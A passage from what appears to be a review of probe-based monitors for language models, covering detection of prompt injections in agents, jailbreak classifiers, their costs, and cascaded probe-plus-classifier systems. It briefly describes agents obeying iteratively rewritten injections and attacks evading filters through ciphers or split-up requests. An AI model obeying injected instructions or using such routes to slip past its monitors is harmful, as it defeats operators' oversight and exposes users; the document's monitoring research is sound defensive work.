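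The study covered eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. At each layer, a linear probe read the hidden state just after the template's word "assistant", before the model wrote anything. This corresponds to position 15 in the earlier example. The causal mask allows this position to attend to both the user's task and the injected instructions in the middle of the context. The model also starts generating its next action from this position, so information relevant to that action is useful there.

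Dong and colleagues trained on eight combinations of task environment, system prompt and attack, then tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best layer in each model reached an AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. The best-layer results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using the test data.

That layer varied widely. It was layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and later in other models. A peak at layer 2 may mean that the probe partly relies on the wording of the injected text, since the model has done little processing by then.

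In the two models where positions were compared, the signal was strongest near the word "assistant" and weaker after the model had written its tool call. A monitor may therefore work better if it checks before the agent acts.

The models didn't always act on the information. When another model kept rewriting an injection until the agent obeyed it, the probes still had AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992 in the two agents tested. The researchers then inserted a short warning against injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe score was high. On difficult tasks, this reduced attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% in Qwen3.5-27B.

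The agents had a context limit of 32,000 tokens, so these results don't show whether a probe that reads only the last token would work on Gemini's much longer prompts. The main Gemini comparison doesn't include such a probe.

### Cost and second checks

The monitors use different data and thresholds, so the results in this table can't rank them.

| Monitor | What it reads | Detection result | Cost |
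|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Layer 31 of 80, all tokens | 43% caught at 1% FPR | About a millionth of a language-model monitor |
| Kramár and colleagues | One middle layer, highest 10-token window | 91% of short attacks caught; 0.7% of ordinary short prompts flagged | Less than 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe alone | All layers, each token as it arrives | 1.4% of attacks succeeded with 0.1% of WildChat flagged | About 377,000 operations per token in a 46-layer example |
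| *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* | All layers, each token as it arrives | TPR at 1% FPR probably 36 points higher than streaming baselines | One linear layer with 262,000 parameters |
| Meyoyan and Del Corro | All layers and tokens of the prompt | F1 of 73.5% to 84.5% on ToxicChat | 3 to 14 milliseconds per prompt |
| Dong and colleagues | Best single layer, one token per turn | AUROC of 0.934 to 0.979 | One linear score per turn |

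Probes use so little compute that operators can run them on all traffic and save a slower classifier for suspicious cases. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weighted the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. During a month-long trial in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

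*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system that used separate models to check inputs and outputs. That system added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. The new system uses 3.5% of the computation that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their version of the earlier design. If their version also added 23.7%, the new system would add less than 1%.

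The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier report's 0.38%, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and a two-stage system without probes refused 0.036%. Adding probes therefore mainly reduced compute and improved resistance to attacks.

Combining a probe with a classifier can also improve detection because they make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe agreed less with a fine-tuned classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. Google DeepMind sent the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error than with the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty in this result was large.

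### Monitoring with bidirectional attention

If the host model used bidirectional attention, a monitor could read any position, including the opening template tokens or the injected words. The operator would have to test several positions, because the best one would depend on the model's training.

The same freedom applies to a separate encoder that screens text before it reaches the main model. The closest measured example is a T5 classifier with 780 million parameters, whose encoder uses bidirectional attention. In tests by Meyoyan and Del Corro, Llama-3.2-3B took 26 milliseconds to process a prompt and produce one token on its own, 40 with the multi-head probe, and 88 with the T5 classifier. The T5 classifier had an F1 of 82.2% on ToxicChat, compared with 84.5% for the probe.

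A bidirectional encoder adds a modest amount of time for a finished prompt, but it has to reprocess the whole text whenever the reply grows or a tool returns new text. Anthropic's separate classifiers can monitor a growing reply with a reasonable amount of compute because they reuse stored states.

If a prompt exceeds the encoder's length limit, the operator has to split it and combine the scores for the pieces, which brings back the pooling problem. A harmful request scattered through a program might also look harmless in every piece.

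A separate encoder may also fail to understand text that the main model can read. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states with five ciphers. Before the model learned the ciphers, the probes had AUROCs of 57% to 67%. After researchers fine-tuned the model to understand them, the same probes reached 96% to 99% without retraining. An encoder used as a filter would have to learn the ciphers separately.
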